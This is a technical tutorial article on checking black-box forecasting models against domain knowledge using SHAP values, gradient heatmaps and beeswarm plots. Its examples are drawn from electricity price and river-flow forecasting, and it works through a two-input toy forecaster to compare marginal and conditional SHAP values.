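# Checking a black-box forecasting model with SHAP plots and gradient heatmaps

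## Why an accurate forecaster still needs checking

Forecasting models predict electricity prices, river flows and the next move of a share price, and many of the most accurate are neural networks or large collections of decision trees. People cannot tell how such a model uses its inputs by reading its internal numbers. Researchers therefore often analyse the model after training, usually with SHAP values, which divide a prediction into the amounts each input adds, and gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction reacts when an input changes. They then plot the results and compare them with what people who know the field would expect.

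### Forecasters and black boxes

A forecaster is a trained model that turns known inputs into a prediction of one or more later values. An input, also called a feature, is one number, such as yesterday's electricity price at 11 pm. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the outcomes in past data. Pesenti and O'Sullivan's *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI* (2025; XAI is short for explainable AI) examines, among others, a network that takes 120 inputs and predicts the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices in France.

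The coefficients of a small linear regression are enough to explain its predictions. If the coefficient on demand is 2, one more unit of demand adds 2 to the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. The French network has no such coefficient. Its 120 inputs feed 233 units, which feed 206 more, which feed the 24 outputs, and each unit in the two middle layers takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it. The network has roughly 81,000 adjustable numbers, and the effect of any one input can depend on the values of the other 119. Tree ensembles are opaque because of the number of trees. A single decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and a short one is easy to follow, but an ensemble averages or adds up more trees than a reader can keep track of.

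A model like this is a black box even to someone who has the code and every weight. *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences*, by Flora, Potvin and colleagues, ranks a linear regression with few inputs as easy to understand, a shallow decision tree as harder, and dense random forests (a common tree ensemble) and deep networks as the hardest. People can understand those last models only approximately, using methods applied from outside the model. These explanations are deliberately approximate because an exact one would be as hard to follow as the model itself.

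O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish three levels of understanding for climate models. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well the model performs, for example its error rate. Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs. Component-level understanding is being able to trace a success or failure to a particular part of the model. SHAP values and gradients can supply statistical understanding, but not component-level understanding.

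### What a low error leaves open

The usual test of a forecaster is its error on past data not used in its training. That test is necessary, but a forecaster can pass it while getting the relation between inputs and outcome badly wrong. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted two simple river models to the same synthetic record of daily flow. One conserves water, while the other loses 15% of its water input to a sink that never appears in its outputs. Hydrologists usually score such models by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. The model that conserves water scored 0.97 and the one that loses it scored 0.93. A widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good.

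A forecaster's accuracy score is sometimes inflated by leakage, which occurs when a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 the project's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, though it collects known failures and so gives no overall rate. Some of these cases come from careless separation of training and test data, which inflates the score but need not change which inputs the model relies on. In others, the model receives an input that stands in for the outcome. For a price forecaster, tomorrow's actual output from gas plants would be such an input, because nobody has that figure when the forecast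 is due. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected four studies of civil-war prediction, the complex models lost their advantage over logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

A legitimate input can still act as a proxy for something else that drives the outcome. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, studied a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. In 672 North American river catchments where the network predicted flow well, they traced its response to isolated pulses of rain, temperature and evaporative demand, which is the amount of water the air could take up. In over 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature went with more simulated flow even when no rain fell. Without snow to melt, warmth should if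 anything reduce flow, because it evaporates water. In snowy catchments, the network often treated evaporative demand as a driver of snowmelt. Poor fit cannot explain these responses, because the study included only catchments where the network predicted flow well. The paper suggests several plausible origins, including seasonal patterns that confound the inputs with one another and a tendency of training to settle on simple shortcuts.

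A proxy works as long as its correlation with the real driver lasts, and test data from the same period as the training data will usually share that correlation. Even a long record covers few of the possible conditions. Li and colleagues describe a river system by six quantities and divide each into ten ranges, which gives a million combinations; forty years of daily data can cover at most 1.5% of them. Wi and Steinschneider (2022), in *Assessing the physical realism of deep learning hydrologic model projections*, found that a network trained on 15 catchments could predict misleading increases in yearly runoff under strong warming. One trained on more than 500 gave mostly realistic projections, but also predicted increases in glacial areas. Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, compared models only on catchments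 where every model fitted well. The networks fitted best, but the size and even the sign of their response to altered weather could depend on the training data.

Electricity markets have changed faster than rivers, so a good score on older data is weak evidence of how a price forecaster would behave now. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, reports in *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026) that the average gap between a day's lowest and highest price in 2025 was about five times its 2020 level, and links the wider gap to solar power. The quantity to forecast has also changed. Forecasters such as the French one predict 24 hourly prices, but SDAC (2025), the system that couples Europe's day-ahead auctions, introduced 15-minute intervals for delivery from 1 October 2025.

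Models that aren't black boxes can have these faults too. Li and colleagues ran up to 37 tests of physical consistency on each of 32 river and land-surface models. The AI-based models passed 74% of the tests that applied to them, and the models that hydrologists had built from physical processes passed 76%. Not every forecaster needs the same scrutiny. If its users refit it often and a bad prediction does little harm, checking its record of errors may be enough. Flora and colleagues accept that some systems need no explanation, but they add that in high-risk work such as severe-weather forecasting, decision-makers want to know why a model made its prediction.

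### The day-ahead electricity market

In a day-ahead market, producers and buyers submit offers and bids for each delivery period of the following day. The auction ranks the producers' offers in a merit order, from cheapest to most expensive, and accepts them in turn until supply meets demand. Gasparella, Koolen and Zucker explain in *The Merit Order and Price-Setting Dynamics in European Electricity Markets* that the last accepted offer sets a uniform price, which every accepted producer receives. In an invented example, wind farms offer 20 gigawatts at almost nothing, nuclear plants 40 gigawatts at €15 per megawatt-hour, and gas plants 20 gigawatts at €80. If demand is 55 gigawatts, the last accepted offer comes from a nuclear plant and the price is €15. If demand is 65 gigawatts, gas is needed and the price is €80. Higher demand should therefore raise the price, while more wind or sun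 should lower it because wind and solar plants cost almost nothing to run and so come first in the merit order. With ten more gigawatts of wind in this example, demand of 65 gigawatts no longer requires gas, and the price falls back to €15.

### What counts as a sensible relation

"Sensible" has to mean something that a plot could contradict. An expert can state four things in advance about an input's effect, that is, about what happens to the prediction when the input changes:

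- **Direction:** whether the prediction rises or falls as the input rises.
- **Shape:** whether the response is a straight line, levels off, or steepens past some point.
- **Timing:** which past or future hours of the input should bear on which predicted hours.
- **Relative size:** which inputs should move the prediction more than others, and roughly by how much.

In the day-ahead market, higher demand should raise prices, and more wind and sun should lower them. Because of the merit order, extra demand should raise prices a little while cheap plants have spare capacity, and a lot once gas plants are needed. A forecast of sunshine at 1 pm should matter mostly for prices around 1 pm. The relative size of different inputs' effects is harder to guess. In a simulation of 2022 by Gasparella and colleagues, gas plants generated 19% of the EU's electricity but set the price 55% of the time, so a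 forecaster for that year should react strongly to the price of gas.

Hydrologists have gone furthest in putting numbers on such expectations. In one test by Li and colleagues, warming the air by 3 °C with the same rain must lower runoff by at least a tenth of the change in evaporative demand. In another, the largest storm is made ten times larger, and at least 10% of the added rain must run off. This catches models whose predicted runoff levels off above the largest flood in their record. A third test requires that a storm not change predictions for the days before it falls. Some expectations hold only under certain conditions, so requiring the same direction of change everywhere would reject good models. Reichert and colleagues expect 1 °C of warming to lower the flow of a warm lowland river, mostly in summer. In a snow-fed mountain river, they expect higher flow in autumn or winter, an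 earlier melt, and lower flow once the snow has gone.

Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, trained a network to predict the next price move and the next trade in a financial market from recent ones. Earlier research suggests that buying should push the price up and selling should push it down, with the effect levelling off for large trades. The network's SHAP values showed this pattern, and the most recent trades and price moves contributed most. Averages they computed directly from the data agreed with the network's overall responses, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of the network or of SHAP.

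None of the four properties requires an input to cause the outcome. Yesterday's price at 11 pm does not cause tomorrow's prices, but it reflects recent fuel costs and demand, so a forecaster can reasonably rely on it. Reichert and colleagues use the name metamorphic testing for changing an input, stating the expected response and checking whether the model agrees. They concede that the experts' knowledge may be biased or incomplete, so a mismatch can mean that the experts are wrong. It is still better to state the expectation before seeing the model's response, because an ingenious expert can find a reason for almost any sign after the fact.

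### Three displays and a toy forecaster

A SHAP value is the part of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction that a rule from game theory assigns to one input. Comparing SHAP values with domain knowledge is already common. For example, Pierzyna, Basu and Saathof (2025) used them in *OTCliM* to check whether tree ensembles that estimate atmospheric turbulence at sites across New York State had learned physically plausible relations. A gradient is the rate at which a prediction changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Three kinds of display show SHAP values and gradients.

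A beeswarm plot has a row of dots for each input, with one dot per case. A dot's position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the input's value. People use the plot to see which inputs matter most and whether high values of an input go with higher or lower predictions.

A dependence plot shows the SHAP values of one input against that input's own values. It is the natural place to look for the shape of that input's effect on the forecast, such as a curve that levels off.

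A gradient heatmap is a coloured grid with inputs along one axis and predicted hours along the other. Each colour stands for an average gradient, so a reader can see which input hours push the forecast for each predicted hour up or down.

Real forecasters are poor material for learning to read these displays, since nobody has the right answer to compare the reading with. A toy forecaster with two inputs gets round that:

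price = 3 × daytime load − 1 × night load

Load is the demand for electricity. Both loads are in standardised units, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and the predicted price is also measured from its average. The two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, so a day with a high night load nearly always has a high daytime load as well. The minus sign seems at odds with the merit order, but there is a similar effect in the French network that Pesenti and O'Sullivan examined, where a higher load forecast for the hours before 5 am lowers the predicted prices for later in the day. They suggest this may be because heavy demand in the early hours brings on inflexible plants, mostly nuclear in France, which cannot easily turn down again when the day begins.

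## What a SHAP value measures

On a day when both loads are one standard deviation above average, the toy forecaster predicts a price of 3 − 1 = 2. Its average prediction is 0. SHAP values split this difference of 2 into one part for the daytime load and one for the night load. The two common definitions of SHAP values give the night load's part opposite signs.

### Credit averaged over orders

SHAP values are based on a rule that Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint venture among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the employees arrive one at a time and each gets credit for the rise in profit on arrival. An employee who has the same skills as a colleague adds a lot by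 arriving before that colleague and little by arriving after. The rule therefore averages each person's credit over every possible order of arrival.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the rule to predictions. The inputs take the place of the employees, and becoming known takes the place of arriving. Write v(S) for the prediction one would make knowing only the inputs in the set S. With M inputs, the SHAP value of input i is

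φᵢ = (1 / M!) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all M! orders in which the inputs could become known, and S is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order. Each bracket is the change in the prediction when i becomes known. Many orders put the same inputs before i, so the SHAP value is also a weighted average of these changes over the possible sets S. The weight of each set is |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!, the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 when i comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two sets that put it in the middle.

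In any single order, the changes add up to v with everything known minus v with nothing known, because each prediction in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The average over orders must have the same total. With every input known, v is the forecaster's actual prediction. With none known, it is the average prediction over the background data. Therefore

sum of all SHAP values = prediction − average prediction

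This property, called additivity (or "efficiency" in game theory), gives SHAP values the same unit as the forecast. Suppose the French network's average prediction for 6 pm is €38 per megawatt-hour and its prediction for tomorrow at 6 pm is €60. The 120 SHAP values for that hour then sum to the difference, €22. Since the network predicts 24 hours, fully explaining one day's forecast takes 120 × 24 = 2,880 SHAP values.

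Shapley's rule has three other properties, and no other rule has all three as well as additivity. Two inputs that always make the same difference to v get equal credit, an input that never changes v gets none, and the SHAP values of a sum of models are the sums of the models' SHAP values. *Analysing drivers and interdependencies in European electricity markets using XAI* (Pesenti and O'Sullivan, 2026) uses the last property. It combines 39 networks, each for a different European price zone, into a model of a single EU price, and the combined model's SHAP values are a weighted average of the networks' values.

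The simpler method of changing one input at a time and recording the change in the prediction can miss inputs that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) give a small example in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*. A model outputs 1 if either of two yes-or-no inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the average output is 3/4. When both inputs are 1, changing either alone leaves the output at 1, so the simpler method gives neither any credit, although the prediction is 1/4 above average. Under Shapley's rule, whichever input becomes known first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/8.

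### Filling in the unknown inputs

A trained network needs a value for every input, so computing v(S) requires stand-in values for the unknown inputs. These values come from the background data, but the formula above does not specify how to choose them.

Marginal SHAP values use stand-ins that have nothing to do with the known inputs:

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵤ) ], where Xᵤ follows its overall distribution

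Here f is the forecaster, xₛ is the known inputs at today's values, Xᵤ is the unknown inputs, and E is an average. In practice, one replaces the known inputs in each background case with today's values, runs the forecaster on the modified cases, and averages the results.

Conditional SHAP values use only stand-ins that fit the known inputs:

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵤ) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

The vertical bar means "given that", so the average covers only cases where the known inputs have today's values. If the known night load is high, most of the stand-in daytime loads will be high too.

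Many papers call marginal values interventional and conditional values observational. The intervention changes the numbers that go into the model, so interventional values don't show what would happen if somebody changed the actual demand for electricity. The two definitions of v agree when every input is known and when none is, so marginal and conditional values always add up to the same total. If the inputs are independent, the individual values agree too.

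### A linear model, and the toy forecaster

For a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ, marginal SHAP values have a simple formula. Let μⱼ be the average of input j in the background data. Averaging a linear function over many stand-in values gives the same result as putting in their mean, so

v(S) = β₀ + (sum of βⱼxⱼ over known inputs) + (sum of βⱼμⱼ over unknown inputs)

When input i becomes known, its term changes from βᵢμᵢ to βᵢxᵢ and all the others stay as they were. The change is the same whichever inputs came earlier, so averaging over orders leaves it alone:

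φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

In a linear model, the SHAP value is the coefficient times the input's distance from its average. The derivation doesn't use the correlations between inputs. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, prove the same formula for conditional SHAP values when the inputs are independent, but it generally fails for those values when the inputs are correlated.

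In the toy forecaster, both loads average 0. On the day when both equal 1, the marginal SHAP value is 3 × (1 − 0) = +3 for the daytime load and −1 × (1 − 0) = −1 for the night load.

We can compute the conditional values by assuming that the two loads follow a joint normal distribution. Their correlation is 0.9, so when either load is 1, the expected value of the other is 0.9. The expected price is therefore 3 × 1 − 0.9 = 2.1 if we know only the daytime load, and 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 if we know only the night load.

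| Inputs known | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Daytime load only | 3 | 2.1 |
| Night load only | −1 | 1.7 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Two inputs can become known in two orders. If the night load becomes known first, the conditional expectation rises from 0 to 1.7, and if it becomes known second, the expectation falls from 2.1 to 2. The changes of +1.7 and −0.1 average +0.8, which is the night load's SHAP value. For the daytime load, the changes are +2.1 and +0.3, which average +1.2. Both pairs of SHAP values sum to 2, but the night load's value has gone from −1 to +0.8 even though the forecaster is the same.

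The night load's conditional SHAP value is positive because a high night load strongly suggests a high daytime load, which has three times the weight in the model. This outweighs the night load's own effect, which is to lower the predicted price. With a correlation of ρ in place of 0.9, the same steps give 2ρ − 1 for the night load and 3 − 2ρ for the daytime load, so the night load's value is negative below a correlation of 0.5 and positive above it. As the correlation approaches 1, each load's share approaches half the credit, and the SHAP values no longer show that the two loads have opposite signs in the model.

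### The choice of background data

A SHAP value compares a case with the background data, so changing the background data can change the value even if the model stays the same. Suppose we explain the same day using a background sample of winter days on which both loads average 1.5. By the formula for a linear model, the daytime load's marginal value becomes 3 × (1 − 1.5) = −1.5 and the night load's becomes +0.5. Both signs have flipped because a load of 1 is high for the year but low for winter. Both explanations are correct, since the first shows why the price is high for the year and the second shows why it is low for winter.

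The survey by Chen and colleagues makes the same point with a medical example. Explaining an older man's predicted risk of death against a background of other older men answers a different question from explaining it against everybody. The survey also shows why a single reference case can be a bad choice, using a linear model of height, weight and gender and a reference case with every input set to zero. For a man's prediction, being male gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model. Averaging over many real cases avoids this particular problem. The survey recommends a random sample if it is large. If the sample has to be small, clustering can help cover the range of the data.

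### How software estimates the values

The French network's 120 inputs form 2¹²⁰ possible sets, about 10³⁶, so nobody can compute the formula in full. All practical methods either sample the sets or use the model's structure to simplify the calculation.

The sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko follows the formula closely. It draws a random order of the inputs and a random background case, then builds two hybrids of that case and today's. In the first, input i and every input before it in the order have today's values, and the rest have values from the background case. The second is the same except that i also has its background value. The first hybrid's prediction minus the second's is one estimate of i's contribution, and the average of many such estimates approaches the SHAP value. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so halving it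 takes four times as many draws.

Kernel SHAP samples sets of known inputs, estimates v for each, and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts v from which inputs are known. With the right weights, the regression coefficients are the SHAP values. Tree SHAP works only for decision trees and ensembles of them, and uses their branches to avoid sampling orders of the inputs. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP approximate SHAP values for neural networks. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers, while Gradient SHAP averages gradients at points between today's case and the background cases.

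Forecasters do not always use the fast methods for networks. *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (Dai, Bader and Gysi, 2026) describes the explanation tool in Darts, an open-source forecasting library. By default, the tool uses permutation SHAP, which samples feature orders and works with any model. The developers decided against Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP because these work only with certain network designs and do not supply the average prediction required for the usual plots.

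Nearly all of this software produces marginal values. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) found this in *shapr* when they compared their own package for conditional values with its competitors. One version of Tree SHAP is meant to estimate conditional values, using the number of training cases that went down each branch, but they report that its estimates are often severely biased.

### Four comparisons of marginal and conditional values

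Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the two definitions depends on what one wants to explain. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". They support their argument with a simulation and three real datasets.

The simulation uses a linear model with three inputs, f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each input has an average of 0 and a value of 1 in the case being explained. When the inputs are independent, the marginal and conditional SHAP values are both 1, 2 and 3. When x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.99, the marginal values stay the same, but the conditional values for those two inputs become almost equal, at 2.495 and 2.505. Sampled estimates of the conditional values also take longer to converge when the correlation is stronger.

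For the mortality model, Chen and colleagues used records of 25,535 people from a US health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). The marginal SHAP value of BMI is zero for everyone because the model has no coefficient for it. When the researchers computed conditional values for the four inputs plus BMI, BMI received some of the credit and the other inputs received less. This happens because a person's BMI helps predict their waist circumference, which the model uses. The effect can be large. If the toy forecaster's formula were just 3 × daytime load, the unused night load would still get a conditional value of 1.35 out of a total of 3.

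An auditor sometimes wants an unused input to receive credit. A lender may drop a protected characteristic from its model but keep other inputs that stand in for it, and conditional SHAP values can reveal the connection. The researchers add that an ordinary correlation analysis could do the same. The BMI result also shows a drawback, because the conditional values of the inputs that the model does use depended on whether BMI was among the inputs to explain.

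In the loan experiment, the researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by marginal and by conditional SHAP value, then set the top ten in each ranking to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen because the experiment measured the log odds of default, and a logistic regression is linear in the log odds. The marginal value βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is therefore exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when input i is set to its average. The experiment does show how the choice of ranking could affect applicants. Someone who follows the conditional ranking may waste effort on something that the lender's model hardly uses.

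In the gene experiment, the researchers took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from any correlated group. When they ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP value, they found more of the 40 with conditional values than with marginal ones, because conditional values can give credit to a gene that the lasso dropped in favour of a correlated one.

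Changing the model removed much of the need for conditional values. The researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs, and marginal values then recovered more of the true genes. They judged this about as effective as using conditional values with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation for the lasso had taken six hours on a laptop. Someone who cares more about the data than about a particular model can therefore change the model and keep the simpler marginal values.

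### Impossible inputs and undeserved credit

The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on the model's output for cases that could never occur. In the toy example, combining a day whose loads are both 1 with a background day whose night load is −2, which is low but plausible, produces a hybrid with a daytime load of 1 and a night load of −2. With a correlation of 0.9, the gap between the two loads has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a gap of 3 is nearly seven standard deviations from the average. The hybrids for the French network are even less realistic, since a random set of known inputs can put a January load at 2 pm next to an August load at 3 pm.

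Impossible combinations of inputs do no harm in the toy forecaster, which is linear everywhere. A neural network has not been trained on such combinations, so its output there may be arbitrary. Jullum and colleagues say that these outputs have little practical relevance and that marginal values can mislead when inputs depend strongly on each other. Aas and colleagues warn that Kernel SHAP may give a completely wrong answer for such dependent inputs, but they judge correctness by the conditional value. Someone who asks how the toy forecaster uses the night load would call the marginal value of −1 right and the conditional value of +0.8 wrong. Impossible inputs are still a concern even for someone who wants to know only about the model.

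Conditional values are based on plausible cases, but they mix the model's behaviour with the correlations in its data. A reader who sees only +0.8 for the night load cannot tell whether the model adds to or subtracts from its forecast when the night load is high. Both kinds of value satisfy Shapley's conditions, including the condition that an input that never changes v gets a value of zero. Under the conditional definition, however, an input can change v even if the model doesn't use it, so an unused input can get a nonzero value.

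Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. One method is to average the predictions for past cases that match the known inputs, but Chen and colleagues point out that almost nobody in a dataset will share a person's height to three decimal places. The French network has four years of training data, or about 1,460 days, and no two of those days will agree on even a handful of hourly prices and loads. Researchers instead accept near matches, assume a normal distribution, or train a second model to fill in the gaps. Nobody knows the true conditional averages except in artificial examples, so it is hard to check how well these methods work. A third family of methods uses knowledge of which inputs cause which, but few people have a causal diagram for 120 inputs.

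Checking a forecaster against domain knowledge requires knowing how it uses its inputs. This favours marginal SHAP values, as long as one remembers that they are computed from hybrid inputs, which mix feature values from different data points.

### A doubtful label in the electricity studies

Pesenti and O'Sullivan probably mislabel the SHAP values in their two electricity studies. In the 2025 study of five markets, they say they use conditional expectation because their purpose is "to explain the models rather than to explain the data", and they cite the 2020 paper and the later survey by Chen and colleagues. But the 2020 paper recommends marginal values for that purpose, and conditional ones for learning about the data. The 2026 study of 39 zones repeats the choice of conditional values and cites the same two papers.

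Both electricity studies name the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, as implemented in the Python library SHAP, as their calculation method. According to the SHAP documentation, the library's sampling tool computes values "under the assumption of feature independence" and replaces a missing input with values from the background data. The survey by Chen and colleagues also classes this method as marginal. A conditional calculation would need a model of how the inputs depend on one another, and neither study describes one.

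The paper that both studies cite for the method suggests how the label "conditional" came about. Štrumbelj and Kononenko define the prediction from a set of known inputs as a conditional expectation. To make the computation manageable, they restrict their algorithm to independently distributed inputs and fill in the unknown inputs from a case drawn at random. According to Jullum and colleagues, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the name SHAP in 2017, also defined v as a conditional expectation but proposed a method that estimates the marginal one. Anyone who took the definition from these papers and the numbers from the software could easily call the result conditional.

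The network SHAP values in both electricity studies are therefore probably marginal. This is an inference from the references and the documentation, and only the code that produced the values could confirm or refute it. The French results fit the inference, because early-morning and later load contribute with opposite signs even though a day with heavy demand at 4 am usually has heavy demand at noon. Conditional values would tend to weaken that contrast, as they do in the toy forecaster. The type of SHAP value is less clear for the tree ensembles that the 2026 study uses for comparison, because Pesenti and O'Sullivan explain those with Tree SHAP and do not name the version.

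If the network's SHAP values are marginal, they suit the stated purpose better than a reader would expect from their label. In that case, the negative contributions of a high early-morning load reflect how the French network uses that input. They also depend on the network's output for many days that have never occurred on any power system.

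## Importance and the beeswarm plot

The French network has 2,880 SHAP values for each day it forecasts, so its four years of training data yield about 4.2 million. A beeswarm plot condenses these values into a few rows of dots, with the inputs that receive the most credit at the top. People often infer more from the order of the rows than the calculation supports.

### Building and reading the plot

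A beeswarm plot shows the SHAP value of every input in every case for a single predicted quantity, such as the price at 6 pm. Each input has a row, and each case is a dot in that row, placed by its SHAP value. The dot's colour shows the input's value, by default from blue for low to red for high, according to *beeswarm plot*, the SHAP library's guide to the display. Overlapping dots pile up, so a row is thicker where many cases have similar SHAP values.

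A beeswarm plot of the toy forecaster would have two rows. With marginal SHAP values, 95% of the daytime load's dots would lie between about −6 and +6, with blue on the left and red on the right. The night load's dots would mostly lie between −2 and +2, with the colours reversed. The day on which both loads equal 1 would appear at +3 in the upper row and −1 in the lower one. The plot doesn't connect those two dots, so a reader cannot see that they belong to the same day.

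A forecasting model with several outputs has a different beeswarm plot for each. *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP*, a tutorial for the Darts forecasting library, predicts electricity consumption in Zurich for each of the next 24 hours from 72 inputs. It draws a separate plot for each predicted hour it examines. The inputs rank differently for the prediction 12 hours ahead than for the one 24 hours ahead, which a single plot combining all the hours would hide.

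### Average size and rare extremes

The SHAP library sorts the rows by average absolute SHAP value and shows the top ten unless the user asks for more. This average is the usual measure of importance:

importance of input i = (1/n) × Σ |φᵢ|

The sum runs over n cases. Importance has the same unit as the forecast, so an importance of €2 per megawatt-hour means that the input's credit is typically about €2, positive or negative. Without the absolute value, positive and negative credits would largely cancel. In a linear model they would cancel completely, because the SHAP value βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) averages zero over the background data. Because it uses absolute values, importance doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the forecast.

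If the toy forecaster's inputs follow a standard normal distribution, their average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The daytime load therefore has an importance of 3 × √(2/π) ≈ 2.39, and the night load has an importance of 0.80.

An average can hide how unevenly an input affects the forecast. One input might change the forecast by €1 every day, while another has no effect on 99 days and changes it by €100 on the hundredth. Both have an importance of €1, so a bar chart would show equal bars, but a beeswarm plot would show a tight cluster for the first input and one dot far from the rest for the second. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) proposed the plot as a replacement for bar charts partly for this reason.

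In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a tree ensemble on data from 14,407 Americans to predict the risk of death over twenty years. Many medical measurements had low importance but a long tail of dots to the right, with no matching tail to the left. These measurements greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people, but didn't lower it as much for anyone.

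A price forecasting model can also have some SHAP values that are far larger than the average. The 2025 study by Pesenti and O'Sullivan covers five markets, including ComEd, a price zone in northern Illinois where the price once reached $840 per megawatt-hour. Some SHAP values for the neural network that forecasts ComEd prices run to a few hundred dollars, yet the average absolute value for its most important input is only $2.51. Someone who worries about price spikes can set the SHAP library to sort the rows by the largest absolute value instead of the average.

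Importance also depends on which cases are averaged. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia, 2026) explains a network that predicts electricity demand in Texas one hour ahead. On normal days, past demand was the most important input and air temperature came third. In 142 extreme events, temperature came first, with 1.8 times its normal importance, and wind speed rose from seventh to fourth. A reader would learn little from a whole-year ranking about how the network behaves in a cold snap, when a bad forecast does the most harm.

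### Large inputs that hardly vary

An input that never changes has an importance of zero, however large its value. Its stand-in values all equal today's value, so revealing the input doesn't change the prediction. In a linear model, importance is the absolute value of the coefficient times the input's average distance from its mean, and the mean itself doesn't affect importance.

Suppose that nuclear plants produce 40 gigawatts on average and typically differ from that average by 2 gigawatts, while solar panels produce 5 gigawatts on average and typically differ by 6. If a linear model lowers its price forecast by €1 for each gigawatt of either, nuclear power has an importance of €2 and solar power an importance of €6.

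Removing the nuclear plants could change the price a lot even if their output has low importance. In the invented auction described earlier, a demand of 55 gigawatts gives a price of €15, but if half of the nuclear plants closed, gas would set the price at €80. Yet as long as the nuclear plants offer the same amount every day, their output has an importance of zero. Importance measures how an input's variation moves predictions within the data, so it can't be used to predict the effect of removing a whole power source.

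### Importance and accuracy

An input can move predictions a lot without improving them. Suppose we add a third input to the toy forecaster that is unrelated to load or price, in standardised units and with a coefficient of 1. Its importance is 0.80, the same as the night load's, even though it raises the average squared error by 1.

Lundberg and colleagues trained a hospital model on one year of records to predict how long procedures would take, then tracked its performance over the next three years. An input for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the model's error at first, but it became less useful and eventually increased the error. New technology and staffing had changed how long procedures for that condition took. The researchers found the problem by applying Shapley's rule to the model's error instead of its prediction.

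Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, turned this idea into a general measure called SAGE. It uses Shapley's formula with a different v:

v(S) = error of the average prediction − error when only the inputs in S are known

The SAGE values of all the inputs add up to the model's reduction in error compared with always predicting the average. An input that makes the predictions worse can get a negative value. In their comparison of methods, Covert and colleagues mark the average absolute SHAP value as unrelated to performance because its calculation doesn't use the actual outcomes.

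In *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*, Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2022) apply a similar method to a model that predicts car loan defaults. They find that the inputs that contribute most to its accuracy may differ from those that contribute most to individual predictions. For forecasting, Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) developed the performance-based Shapley value in *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, which divides a forecasting model's error on new data exactly among the inputs. They also propose a score for how well the ranking of inputs by this value agrees with their ranking by importance in the training data, and illustrate both on forecasts of US inflation.

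The distinction matters most when an analyst computes importance on the training data, where a model may have fitted noise. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), another study of inflation forecasts, warns that an input can look important for this reason alone. It refits and explains its model at every forecasting step, so that each explanation concerns a case outside the training data. Pesenti and O'Sullivan explained their five price forecasters on the training sets, so their importances describe what the networks learned, which may include noise.

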